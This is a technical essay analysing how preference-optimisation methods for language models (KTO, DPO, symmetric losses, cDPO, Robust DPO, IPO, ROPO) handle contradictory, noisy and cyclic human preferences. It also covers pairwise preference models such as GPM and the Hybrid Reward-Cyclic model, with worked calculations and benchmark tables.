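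This holds for both a 51% majority and a 99% majority, because $p$ only scales the bracket. The always-A policy stops being optimal once the reference model's gap in favour of B exceeds roughly 22. So the conference claim fails for the most adverse reference models, which a worst-case guarantee is meant to cover.

The failure matters little in practice because KTO training passes no gradient through the reference point. The optimiser therefore never exploits the better mixture and keeps pushing A up and B down. The revised wording describes this correctly because it refers to the update rather than the optimum.

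### Same direction, different stopping points

The revised theorem applies different standards to the two methods. Its result for DPO is about which answer the final policy is more likely to write, while its result for KTO is about the direction of each update.

Judging both methods by the same standard narrows the difference considerably. At the start of training, DPO gives every chosen response a push of $\beta/2$ and every rejected response the opposite push. KTO with equal weights, on the same pairs split in two, gives pushes of $\beta/4$. If the first update uses the whole dataset, the two methods' updates differ only by a factor of two, which the higher learning rates that suit KTO offset. This is true of any converted dataset, however many contradictions, cycles or flips it contains, so the methods can diverge only after the model has moved from its starting point.

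They diverge because DPO has a point at which its average push on A is zero. The pushes on A below are averages per record for a pair on which 60% prefer A, with $\beta = 0.1$ and A and B equally far on either side of KTO's reference point. A negative number means A is pushed back down.

| Gap in log-ratio already gained by A | DPO push on A | KTO push on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.010 | +0.005 |
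| 4.1 | 0 | +0.005 |
| 20 | −0.028 | +0.004 |
| 40 | −0.038 | +0.002 |

DPO raises A until the model's implied preference matches the 60% in the data, and lowers A if something else pushes it past that point. KTO keeps raising A, with a gradient that shrinks but never changes sign. In practice, it stops when the gradient becomes negligible or the training budget runs out.

So DPO also moves in the majority's direction, raising its choice relative to the other answer all the way from the reference model to DPO's fitted margin. KTO doesn't guarantee that the model will end up likelier to write the majority's choice after a training run of ordinary length. If the reference model favours B by 10 in log-probability, KTO has to move the log-ratios 10 apart before A becomes likelier. With a 60% majority, its push is only a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone agreed, and with a 51% majority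 only a fiftieth.

With KTO, unlike pairwise methods, the size of the majority affects only how fast the model learns, not the policy it ends up with. That helps when the minority records are errors, but does harm when they accurately reflect how divided people are.

### From contradictions to cycles

Ethayarajh and colleagues present the theorem as evidence about "feedback intransitivity", and the February version moves directly from people who contradict each other to a dataset with intransitive preferences. Strictly speaking, this is a mistake, because the theorem covers only two responses and a cycle needs at least three. The formula is easy to extend to larger sets.

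If a response won a share $w$ of its comparisons, then $w$ of its marks are good and $1-w$ are bad. With equal label weights of 1, the average push on it per mark is

$$\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)(2w-1)$$

Its direction depends only on whether the response won more than half of its comparisons.

In a balanced cycle, such as the sky example, every response has a win share of one half, so KTO's upward and downward pushes on each response cancel throughout training. Bradley-Terry training gives the three answers equal scores, so a model that starts from the reference policy stays there under both methods. The methods again differ only if other data have already moved the answers apart. If many other prompts had taught the model to prefer vivid answers, KTO would leave that preference in place on the sky question, while DPO would push the three answers back toward equal scores.

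In the previous section's 90/60/60 cycle, the win shares are 0.65 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.50 for C. KTO pushes A up and B down with equal strength at first and gives C no net push. The resulting order is A, C, B, the same as in the Bradley-Terry fit. Neither method can use the fact that most people prefer C to A.

The two methods again differ in where they stop. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO stops when A is about 65 times more likely relative to C than it was in the reference model, as the Bradley-Terry scores imply. KTO would continue to raise A because A has a 65% win share, even though that share combines one large win over B with one narrow loss to C. The theorem therefore gives KTO no advantage on cycles in the strict sense, since KTO treats them much as DPO does but raises the favoured response further.

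### Unequal label weights

All of this assumes equal label weights. With unequal weights, the net push on a response has the sign of $\lambda_D w - \lambda_U(1-w)$, so KTO raises a response only if its share of good marks satisfies

$$w > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}$$

With equal weights, the threshold is 50%. If developers copied the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman measured in people and set $\lambda_U$ to 2.25 and $\lambda_D$ to 1, the threshold would be 69%. KTO would then make both answers less likely on a pair with a 60% majority.

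Small departures from neutral weighting occur in practice. On imbalanced samples from three public datasets, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the best results when desirable examples carried a third more total weight than undesirable ones; on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written judgments, equal weights worked best. If developers applied the four-to-three ratio to balanced pairs, the threshold would fall to 43%. KTO would then raise both answers, including the one most annotators had rejected, whenever the majority was smaller than 57%, though it would raise the majority's choice faster at first.

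Weights can also restore neutrality. If a developer has thrown away nine tenths of the good marks, an answer that won half of its comparisons has one good mark for every ten bad ones, a share of 9%. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 10 and $\lambda_U$ to 1 moves the threshold to the same 9%. Native labels don't allow this calculation, because the share of thumbs-up depends on how strict users are and on which users click. The same dataset could then produce a push in either direction, depending on weights that developers usually choose by trial and error.

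### Good answers with strong opponents

Conversion can give KTO misleading labels even on noiseless data, because win shares ignore the strength of the opposition. Suppose everyone agrees that A is better than B and B is better than C, and annotators compare B nine times with A and once with C, without error. Conversion labels B bad nine times and good once, so KTO treats the second-best answer as bad in nine of ten examples.

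C does better than B, although it is the worst of the three, because it appeared in only one comparison and so has only one bad mark. Over a pass through the data, the initial downward pushes add up to eight units on B and one on C, so the model learns to avoid B more strongly.

DPO's first step is the same as KTO's, so it also lowers B more than C. The model now ranks B below C, which contradicts the one record of B over C, so that record's weight rises toward 1. The nine records of A over B lose weight because the model already ranks A above B. Further training puts B back above C. KTO doesn't make this correction, because splitting the pairs leaves no record that connects B to C.

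If most prompts have just two answers, the same problem appears across prompts. Suppose a decent model's answers are usually paired with those of a much better model. Nearly all of the decent answers become undesirable examples, including many that users would have liked. KTO then learns to avoid whatever those answers have in common, such as their tone or format. DPO also pushes them down, but only relative to the better answers they are paired with, and its updates shrink once the pair is in the right order by a wide margin.

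Native binary labels don't have this defect, since a user who sees only B can give it a thumbs-up without knowing that A exists. The defect comes from converting pairs into binary labels, and Ethayarajh and colleagues had pairwise data in mind when they recommended KTO for noisy and intransitive preferences.

### Majority rule as a goal

The revised theorem counts siding with the majority as the better outcome. Whether it is depends on why people disagree.

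If a question has one right answer and the minority are mistaken, a developer wants majority rule. A model that reproduced a 60/40 split on a factual question would give the wrong answer 40% of the time. KTO pushes the model past the observed share, which is an advantage here, provided that the majority in the data is also the majority in the population. With few labels it often isn't. If 45% of people prefer A and a developer asks five of them at random, A will win the vote about 41% of the time. KTO would then push the model toward the less popular answer, while DPO would at least settle at a margin that reflects a close vote.

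If people have different tastes, majority rule satisfies the most people but never the minority. Suppose 60% of users like only answer A and 40% like only answer B. A model that always writes A satisfies 60% of users. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B the rest satisfies 52% on average, but it gives the minority the answer they like 40% of the time.

The gap matters more if the stakes are unequal. Most readers might slightly prefer a short answer that the rest can't follow, and win counts don't measure how much each reader gains or loses.

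Theorem 4.2 in the KTO paper shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the optimal policy unchanged, but can change the value that people get from the answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues infer that maximising the likelihood of preferences is not the same as maximising human utility, and that KTO, which aims at utility directly, may do better in open-ended evaluation. The distinction is sound, but the inference about KTO is undermined when the binary labels come from splitting preference pairs, because splitting a pair can't recover how good either answer was.

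DPO doesn't reliably protect minority preferences either. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely and 60% of people prefer A, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ produces B 1.7% of the time when choosing between the two. It would match the 60/40 split only at $\beta = 1$. In the theorem's worst case, the reference model's prior leaning protects the minority's answer, but that leaning may be unrelated to what the minority wants.

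In their impact statement, Ethayarajh and colleagues write that KTO with equal weights resolves contradictions in the majority's favour, which many theories of fairness would reject. They mention John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how well the worst-off fare. They also warn that annotators may not represent the wider population, so the majority in a dataset can be a minority outside it. Deploying such models widely could also make people's preferences more uniform, since those preferences respond to the models people use. They see binary labels, which are cheap and abundant, as a partial remedy because developers could collect feedback from groups they now miss and train separate models for different users. One open problem they list is designing a loss that can resolve contradictions according to different ideas of fairness.

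*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, says in its summary of the method that the KTO paper showed KTO "is resilient towards noise in the preference data". It doesn't mention the original paper's conditions about the amount of noise and the risk of underfitting.

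## Whether robustness comes from the label format or the shape of the loss

Switching from DPO to KTO changes the label format from pairs to single labels, and changes the loss from one that can grow without limit to one that levels off. Developers can make either change without the other. According to the mathematics, most of the protection against random flips comes from the shape of the loss, while the label format matters for one-sided errors and for cycles.

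### Why some losses survive random flips

Let $u$ be the input to the loss. In DPO, $u$ is the margin between the two implied rewards, and in KTO it is a response's scaled distance from the reference point. In both methods, flipping a label changes the loss from $\ell(u)$ to $\ell(-u)$. A loss is symmetric if $\ell(u) + \ell(-u) = K$ for every $u$, where $K$ is a constant.

If every label has the same chance $e$ of being a flip, the expected loss on a record is

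$$(1-e)\,\ell(u) + e\,\ell(-u) = (1-e)\,\ell(u) + e\,\big(K - \ell(u)\big) = (1-2e)\,\ell(u) + eK$$

The flips multiply the clean loss by $1-2e$ and add a constant. If $e$ is below one half, models therefore rank the same by expected loss on noisy labels as by loss on clean ones, and the same model is best on both. With $K = 1$ and 20% flips, for example, two models with clean losses of 0.30 and 0.35 would have expected noisy losses of 0.38 and 0.41. The average gradient would keep its direction but be 40% shorter.

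KTO's loss meets the condition when both label weights are 1. It is $1-\sigma(u)$ for a desirable response and $\sigma(u)$ for an undesirable one, and these add up to 1 whatever the reference point is. Label flips don't change KTO's estimate of the reference point, because that estimate uses no labels. With unequal weights, the sum is $\lambda_D + (\lambda_U - \lambda_D)\,\sigma(u)$, which varies with $u$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

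DPO's loss is not symmetric, because the sum $-\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-u)$ grows with the size of the margin, from 1.39 at a margin of zero to 4.04 at a margin of 4. Flipped labels therefore add a penalty on wide margins, which is why DPO's fitted margins shrink on noisy data. The order of the responses stays the same if every pair can have its own margin. But a single network has to fit many pairs at once, and the extra penalty can change which of two imperfect networks has the lower loss.

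The guarantee for symmetric losses applies to the average over unlimited data. With one record per pair and a large enough network, a symmetric loss is still lowest when the model fits every record, including the flipped ones. KTO's vanishing gradient on strongly contradicted examples helps in that situation, but symmetry alone doesn't provide it. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) addresses limited data for a family of losses that includes DPO's, and describes how generalisation decays at different noise rates and sample sizes.

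### Symmetric losses on pairs

The derivation doesn't require single labels. SymPO, introduced in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeps DPO's pairs and implied rewards but replaces $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the margin, with a symmetric loss. One version uses the sigmoid loss $1-\sigma(d)$, the same function as KTO's, and another uses a ramp loss, which is linear in the middle and flat at both ends. In the paper's language-model tests, the sigmoid version had a higher win rate than DPO at every flip rate tested, including zero.

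According to their theory, DPO's fitted margins reflect the size of the majority, but a symmetric loss recovers only which response the majority prefers. The margin that minimizes a symmetric loss is infinite whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so training relies on a small number of passes, or on gradients that shrink, to keep the model from pushing the margin too far.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that the direction is enough to improve on the reference model's average true reward, provided the learned rewards rank all responses correctly. The guarantee is modest because it sets no minimum for the improvement. It also assumes that a true reward exists and that the majority always prefers the response with more of it, which rules out cycles. They acknowledge that the result holds in the limit of unlimited data and doesn't fully extend to finite samples.

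The published version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), drops "Robust" from the title and describes SymPO's results under high noise as "competitive or higher" than those of existing robust methods. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* applies a related idea to the reinforcement-learning stage of the older two-step procedure. In that stage, a reward model's mistakes can push a response's probability in the wrong direction, much as flipped labels do.

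### Errors that favour one side

Flips are often more common in one direction. For pairs, Nishimori and colleagues use the same swapping argument as Liang and colleagues, and also derive the resulting flip rate. Suppose the first response is truly better in a share $\pi$ of pairs, and annotators err on those pairs at rate $\varepsilon_p$ and on the others at rate $\varepsilon_n$. Random swaps give both labels the same flip rate, $\pi\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi)\varepsilon_n$.

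This works for an annotator who tends to click the left-hand answer, if the software places the answers at random. It doesn't work if position depends on content. Suppose a file always lists GPT-4's answer first and GPT-3's second, and only 30% of people prefer GPT-4's answer to a certain prompt. Those people record their preference correctly, but 40% of the others mistakenly choose GPT-4's answer too, perhaps because its style impresses them. GPT-4's answer then wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58% of the records. Swapping the columns at random gives both labels a flip rate of 28%, but GPT-4's answer still wins 58% of the time. If the errors were independent of the answers, it would win only 41% of the time at the same flip rate.

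The proof in the 2025 preprint matches only the average flip rates, so it also requires position to be unrelated to content. The preprint's motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4 regardless of quality, breaks that condition. Nishimori and colleagues list errors that depend on the responses as a limitation, and note that people are more likely to mislabel pairs of similar answers.

Native binary labels are more exposed to errors that favor one label, because there is no second response to swap. If everyone who would approve of an answer on reflection gives it a thumbs-up, and so do 40% of those who would disapprove, an answer that 20% of people would approve of on reflection gets 52% thumbs-up. KTO with equal weights then makes that answer more likely. A developer who knew both error rates could correct for this with the label weights. Here, a true approval rate of 50% would show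 up as 70%, so setting $\lambda_U$ to 7/3 of $\lambda_D$ would move KTO's threshold back to 50% true approval. But product logs don't contain those error rates. Binary labels converted from pairs behave like pairs here, since flipping a pair makes both of its labels wrong.

### KTO's test of its own loss

In a 2024 experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the label format fixed and changed the loss. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass over UltraFeedback with several versions of KTO. They tested the resulting models on benchmarks including BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

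| Training method | Loss on a desirable response | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | $1-\sigma(u)$ | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| KTO with a log-sigmoid value | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| KTO with a straight-line value | $1-u$ | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| DPO on the original pairs | – | 44.1 | 40.0 |

Replacing KTO's bounded value function with the log-sigmoid lowered its score by 9.4 points on BBH and 11.0 on GSM8K, leaving it close to DPO on both. If single labels had caused KTO's lead, the log-sigmoid version should have kept it. The change lowered scores by only 0.3 points each on MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming), but standard KTO barely led DPO on those benchmarks.

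The result only suggests that a bounded loss helps with noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not flip any labels for this test or measure how many were already wrong, so the bounded loss may have helped for some other reason. Ordinary tuning moved the scores by similar amounts. Standard KTO scored 45.0 on GSM8K with $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 0.1, and 30.5 on BBH when desirable examples had half the usual weight. The log-sigmoid version starts with gradients twice as large as standard KTO's, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that performance depends more on the learning rate than on any other setting.

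Symmetry makes random flips harmless on average, but a loss also has to level off to be useful in training. The straight-line version is symmetric too, since $1-u$ and $1+u$ always add up to 2, but it still collapsed on BBH. Its gradient never fades, so the model can keep lowering the loss by making undesirable responses ever less likely. Nishimori and colleagues found something similar with pairs of handwritten digits, where the network had to give the larger digit a higher score. Without added flips, the straight-line loss reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for DPO's logistic loss and 91.2% for the sigmoid.

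### Repairs to DPO

Several methods keep the pairs and change how DPO responds to flipped labels. They differ mainly in what a developer must know about the noise in advance.

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It treats each record as if it had a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong and mixes DPO's loss on the recorded order with its loss on the reverse order:

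$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)$$

For a pair with a single record, the best margin becomes $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ instead of infinity, or about 2.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That limits memorisation, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips. If everyone prefers A and 20% of the records are flips, DPO fits 80% and a margin of 1.39. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, cDPO pulls the 80% further toward one half, to 68%, and the margin falls to 0.75. (Liang and colleagues and Nishimori and colleagues both print the two weights the wrong way round. In the latter's test without flips, the printed formula would have reversed every preference, yet cDPO scored about the same as DPO, so that one is presumably a misprint.)

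Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reverse loss instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To check that this removes the bias, write $L$ for the loss on the true order and $L'$ for the loss on the reverse. A record is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected value is

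$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L' - \varepsilon L\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L = L$$

The $L'$ terms cancel and DPO's clean loss remains. The same formula works for other pairwise losses. It gives back a symmetric loss unchanged except for a shift and rescaling, because there was no bias to remove.

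Robust DPO's correction depends on using the right flip rate, $\varepsilon$. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of the labels are flipped, A wins in 74% of the records. Robust DPO fits $(0.74-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 90% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A guess of 0.1 gives 80%, while a guess of 0.3 gives 110%, which no margin can produce, so the margin grows without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the rate is known and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

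With one record per pair, Robust DPO could memorise flipped labels more readily than DPO does. Its gradient weight on every record, right or wrong, is DPO's plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this makes the updates from flipped records larger too, and they rely on correct records being the majority. Their proof also bounds the size of the model's parameters, which rules out infinite margins.

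IPO, the squared loss of Azar and colleagues, needs no flip rate. It gives each record a finite target for the difference between the two log-ratios:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target gap is 5. If a share $p$ of the records favours A, the best gap is $(2p-1)$ times the target, so a 70% majority gives a gap of 2, compared with 8.5 under DPO. Random flips at rate $e$ shrink every gap by the factor $1-2e$ but preserve their order. IPO keeps the gap from growing without bound, but its squared loss still gives flipped records a lot of influence. Once the model has reached the target on some type of pair, correct records produce no gradient on the gap, while a flipped one produces twice as much as it would have at the start.

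Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reweight the records according to how well the current model agrees with them. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

$$-\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\log\sigma(d)}{\beta'}\right)\right]$$

where the average runs over the records. In the paper's toy example, a correct record has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped one has −1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$ their weights are about 2 and 0. With the default of $\beta' = 1$ they would be 1.42 and 0.58, and as $\beta'$ grows the weights even out and the method turns back into DPO. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising against the worst case, but the formula favours the records that the model already finds likely.

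At the default setting, the exponential and the logarithm inside the average cancel, leaving $-\log \mathbb{E}[\sigma(d)]$. A model minimises this exactly when it minimises the average of $1-\sigma(d)$, the sigmoid loss in SymPO. The two methods therefore have the same best-fitting models, although they scale their updates differently from batch to batch. Wu and colleagues' method doesn't require a flip rate, but the best $\beta'$ falls as noise increases. They concede that some applications will need tuning.

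ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, also mainly uses the sigmoid loss. Its loss is a weighted sum of $1-\sigma(d)$ and DPO's loss, with the sigmoid term weighted $\alpha$ times as heavily; they use $\alpha = 14$. Because of the DPO term, the whole loss isn't strictly bounded. They keep that term partly out of concern for minority preferences and partly because its heavier weights may help on clean data.

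By default, ROPO also discards the 20% of records with the highest loss. To avoid losing those prompts, it samples three new responses for each one, pairs them with the original responses, treating the originals as the losers, and adds the pair with the lowest loss. The share to discard is a guess about the noise, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed share may remove too much or too little.

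The table compares the gradient weight each loss gives one record. At a margin of 2, the model ranks the pair as the record does, and at a negative margin it ranks the pair in the opposite order. The settings are $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 14$.

| Loss | Weight at margin 2 | At margin −2 | At margin −6 | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | Nothing about noise |
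| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.80 | Amount of smoothing |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 1.33 | The flip rate |
| ROPO | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.26 | $\alpha$ and the share to discard |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.002 | Nothing about noise |

Only the last two losses give a strongly contradicted record less weight than a mildly contradicted one. At its default setting, Dr. DPO weights records in the same proportions as the sigmoid loss. KTO's weights follow the same curve, so pairwise training can discount outliers as KTO does, but this also discounts rare but correct records.

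### Single labels with a logarithmic loss

The remaining combination is single labels with an unbounded loss, as in KTO's log-sigmoid version. This version amounts to an ordinary binary classifier that predicts whether a response is desirable, with the reference point as its threshold. Binary Classifier Optimization, another method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, also uses the implied reward as a classifier's score and trains it with cross-entropy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes a similar approach for separate reward models, arguing that a reward model used to pick the best response only has to rank responses correctly.

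Flips affect such a classifier much as they affect DPO. If a share $w$ of a response's labels are good, the best score is $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, and random flips pull every score toward zero without changing the order. Good answers that were mostly compared with better ones still get low scores under either loss, because the label format causes this problem.

The next table compares the four combinations, with the reference point fixed for the single-label methods. The third column is for a pair where 60% of people prefer A, with $\beta = 0.1$. The fourth is for a balanced cycle like the one in the sky example.

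| Labels and loss | Example | Log-ratio gap between A and B | Balanced cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, logarithmic | DPO | Settles at 4.1 | Pulls the answers to equal scores |
| Pairs, sigmoid | SymPO | Keeps widening | Drifts to one of three rankings |
| Single, logarithmic | KTO with log-sigmoid | Settles at 8.1 | Pulls every answer to the reference point |
| Single, sigmoid | KTO | Keeps widening | No net push on any answer |

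KTO and SymPO use the same loss but different label formats, and both favor the majority preference on a contradicted pair. In KTO, this behavior therefore comes from the loss rather than the label format.

On a cycle, the label format matters once the loss is a sigmoid. SymPO's average loss is 0.50 when the three sky answers have equal scores. If the model ranks them A, B, C with wide margins, the ranking matches two of the three majorities and five ninths of the records, so the loss falls to 0.44. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B give the same loss. Equal scores are therefore unstable, and small accidents of training decide which answer ranks first. KTO avoids this on converted labels because each answer has as many good marks as bad ones.

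On the lopsided 90/60/60 cycle, DPO and KTO both rank the answers A, C, B, which reverses two of the three majorities. The sigmoid loss on pairs favours A, B, C or C, A, B, each of which reverses only one. It can do this because it depends on which answer beat which, while DPO's loss depends only on each answer's total wins. But the sigmoid loss scores those two rankings equally, so it doesn't determine whether C is the best answer or the worst.

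## Pairwise methods that can represent a cycle

SymPO can distinguish a cycle from its reverse, but it can't represent the cycle because it gives each answer only one score, as do DPO, KTO and separate Bradley-Terry reward models. To represent a cycle, a model has to score pairs of answers.

The simplest way to represent a cycle is to train a network that reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first one wins. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out two drawbacks. The network needs one pass per pair, so comparing 64 responses with one another takes 2,016 passes, while a reward model needs only 64. The predicted winner can also depend on which response comes first. The paper proposes the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each response once, as a reward model does, but outputs several numbers instead of one.

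### Three answers on a circle

In the smallest version of GPM, each response gets two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which one can draw as an arrow on a plane. Zhang and colleagues call this arrow the response's embedding. The score for response $i$ over response $j$ is

$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

and the logistic function turns it into a probability, as in Bradley-Terry. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score (mathematicians call this skew-symmetry), so the two probabilities always add up to one and presentation order has no effect.

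If all arrows have length one, the score is the sine of the angle from $i$ counterclockwise to $j$. A response therefore beats everything in the half-circle counterclockwise from it and loses to everything in the other half. The three sky answers form a cycle if their arrows are 120 degrees apart:

| Answer | Angle | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| B | 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| C | 240° | −0.50 | −0.87 |

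The score for A over B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.50) = 0.87. The score for B over C is (−0.50)(−0.87) − (0.87)(−0.50), which is also 0.87, as is the score for C over A. So each answer beats the next one 70% of the time. If we multiply the scores by 0.8, the probabilities become two thirds, which matches the shares among Ann, Ben and Carla. Bradley-Terry would predict 50% for all three pairs.

GPM contains Bradley-Terry as a special case. If every response has $b = 1$, the score reduces to $a_i - a_j$, a difference between two rewards.

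Larger versions add up the scores from several planes, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ numbers per response are enough to reproduce any set of preferences among $k$ responses. One plane is enough for the 90/60/60 cycle, which Bradley-Terry missed by about 20 points on every pair, if the arrows can differ in length. The arrows are 120 degrees apart, with lengths of 1.59 for A and B and 0.29 for C. Zhang and colleagues normally fix the length at one to keep training stable, and the cycle then needs two planes.

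### GPM on constructed and ordinary data

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to one prompt that formed a loop when the criterion changed between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on truthfulness. They made four sets of 216 to 363 instances, each leaving out one of the four criteria. They then trained a GPM and a Bradley-Terry model on each set, starting from the language model Gemma-2B.

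| Criterion left out | Bradley-Terry accuracy | GPM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 62.4% | 100% |
| Honesty | 61.6% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Helpfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry model to random guessing, which slightly understates its performance. A ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if the test covered each cycle in full, the model could score at most 66.7%. Three of the four results are close to that.

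The test shows that GPM can store a cycle. It is only weak evidence that GPM can do so for new responses, because the model trained for 50 passes over a few hundred instances and the test pairs recombined responses from the training set. The test also doesn't show how often preferences are cyclic, since Zhang and colleagues created the cycles by switching criteria. GPT-4 also gave each UltraFeedback response an overall score, and those scores can't form a cycle. An appendix presents several examples that Zhang and colleagues consider cyclic without a change of criteria, but a few selected examples can't show how common such cycles are.

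On ordinary data, the advantage is smaller and depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. With Gemma-2B, the Bradley-Terry model scored 74.9% and a two-number GPM scored 80.3%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and got 79.8% for Bradley-Terry and 81.0% for the GPM. The two GPM scores are close, so most of the original lead came from a weaker Bradley-Terry baseline.

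Zhang and colleagues also used the two kinds of preference model to train Llama-3-8B chatbots and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. After three rounds, the GPM-trained chatbots had higher raw win rates in all four comparisons, but their answers were 17% to 65% longer. Their length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers, were lower in all four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but a stronger length bias would produce the same figures.

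### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most preferences presumably contain a lot of plain ranking, which a single GPM plane represents badly when a cycle is present. Suppose everyone prefers a fourth sky answer, D, to A, B and C. D's arrow can only beat arrows in one half of the circle, but the arrows for A, B and C are spread around the whole circle, so in the model D must lose to at least one of them.

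Huang and colleagues add an ordinary reward to fix this. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) scores a pair as

$$s(i \succ j) = (r_i - r_j) + c(i,j)$$

where $r$ is a Bradley-Terry reward and $c$ is a GPM score. If the cyclic scores never exceed 0.8 in either direction, D needs a reward only 1 higher than the others to beat all three.

The design follows a theorem that any table of pairwise scores splits uniquely into a transitive part and a cyclic part. To find the transitive part, average each response's scores against all the responses, counting zero for itself, and take the differences between these averages. Whatever remains is cyclic. For the 90/60/60 example, we first convert the percentages to log-odds:

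| Comparison | Log-odds in the data | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (90%) | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| B over C (60%) | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C over A (60%) | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The transitive part ranks the answers A, C, B, as Bradley-Terry and KTO did. The cyclic part on its own would make each answer beat the next in the cycle 73% of the time. Bradley-Terry and KTO both discard it.

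Huang and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of planes guarantees that GPM can represent a dominant answer alongside cyclic ones. Their proof first fixes the arrows of the cyclic answers in an arrangement that uses every plane. A trained GPM with two planes could instead store the same cycle in one plane and use the other for the ranking, so the explicit reward is probably helpful rather than necessary. In their synthetic test, with three cyclic answers and one dominant one, HRC learned the dominant answer faster than a four-number GPM and ended with higher accuracy, while the two-number GPM failed.

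On RewardBench 2, which asks a model to pick the best of four responses, the gains over Bradley-Terry were small. The averages below cover six categories of question.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPM, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| HRC, two cyclic numbers | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| HRC, four cyclic numbers | 57.1% | 70.7% |

Adding the cyclic part to a Bradley-Terry reward therefore raised Gemma's score by 1.7 points and Llama's by 0.85, and making that part larger lowered both scores. Huang and colleagues emphasise the category of questions with several equally correct answers, but the scores there are consistent with a set of only 102 questions. HRC's lead over Bradley-Terry would then be two questions for Gemma and one for Llama. Changing technical details, such as how the prompt weights the cyclic part, moved the overall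 average by up to 1.1 points.

Even these gains may not come from modelling cycles. The cyclic part is free of ranking information only if the arrows average to zero. In the trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), roughly half the length of a single arrow. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may also have captured some of the ranking.

Their chatbot training also indicates how much the cyclic part adds. They used SPPO, a self-play method that raises the probability of responses that beat the model's other samples, and GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting chatbots. After three rounds, replacing Bradley-Terry with HRC raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.1% to 43.0% with the Gemma preference models, and from 40.56% to 40.62% with the larger Llama preference models.

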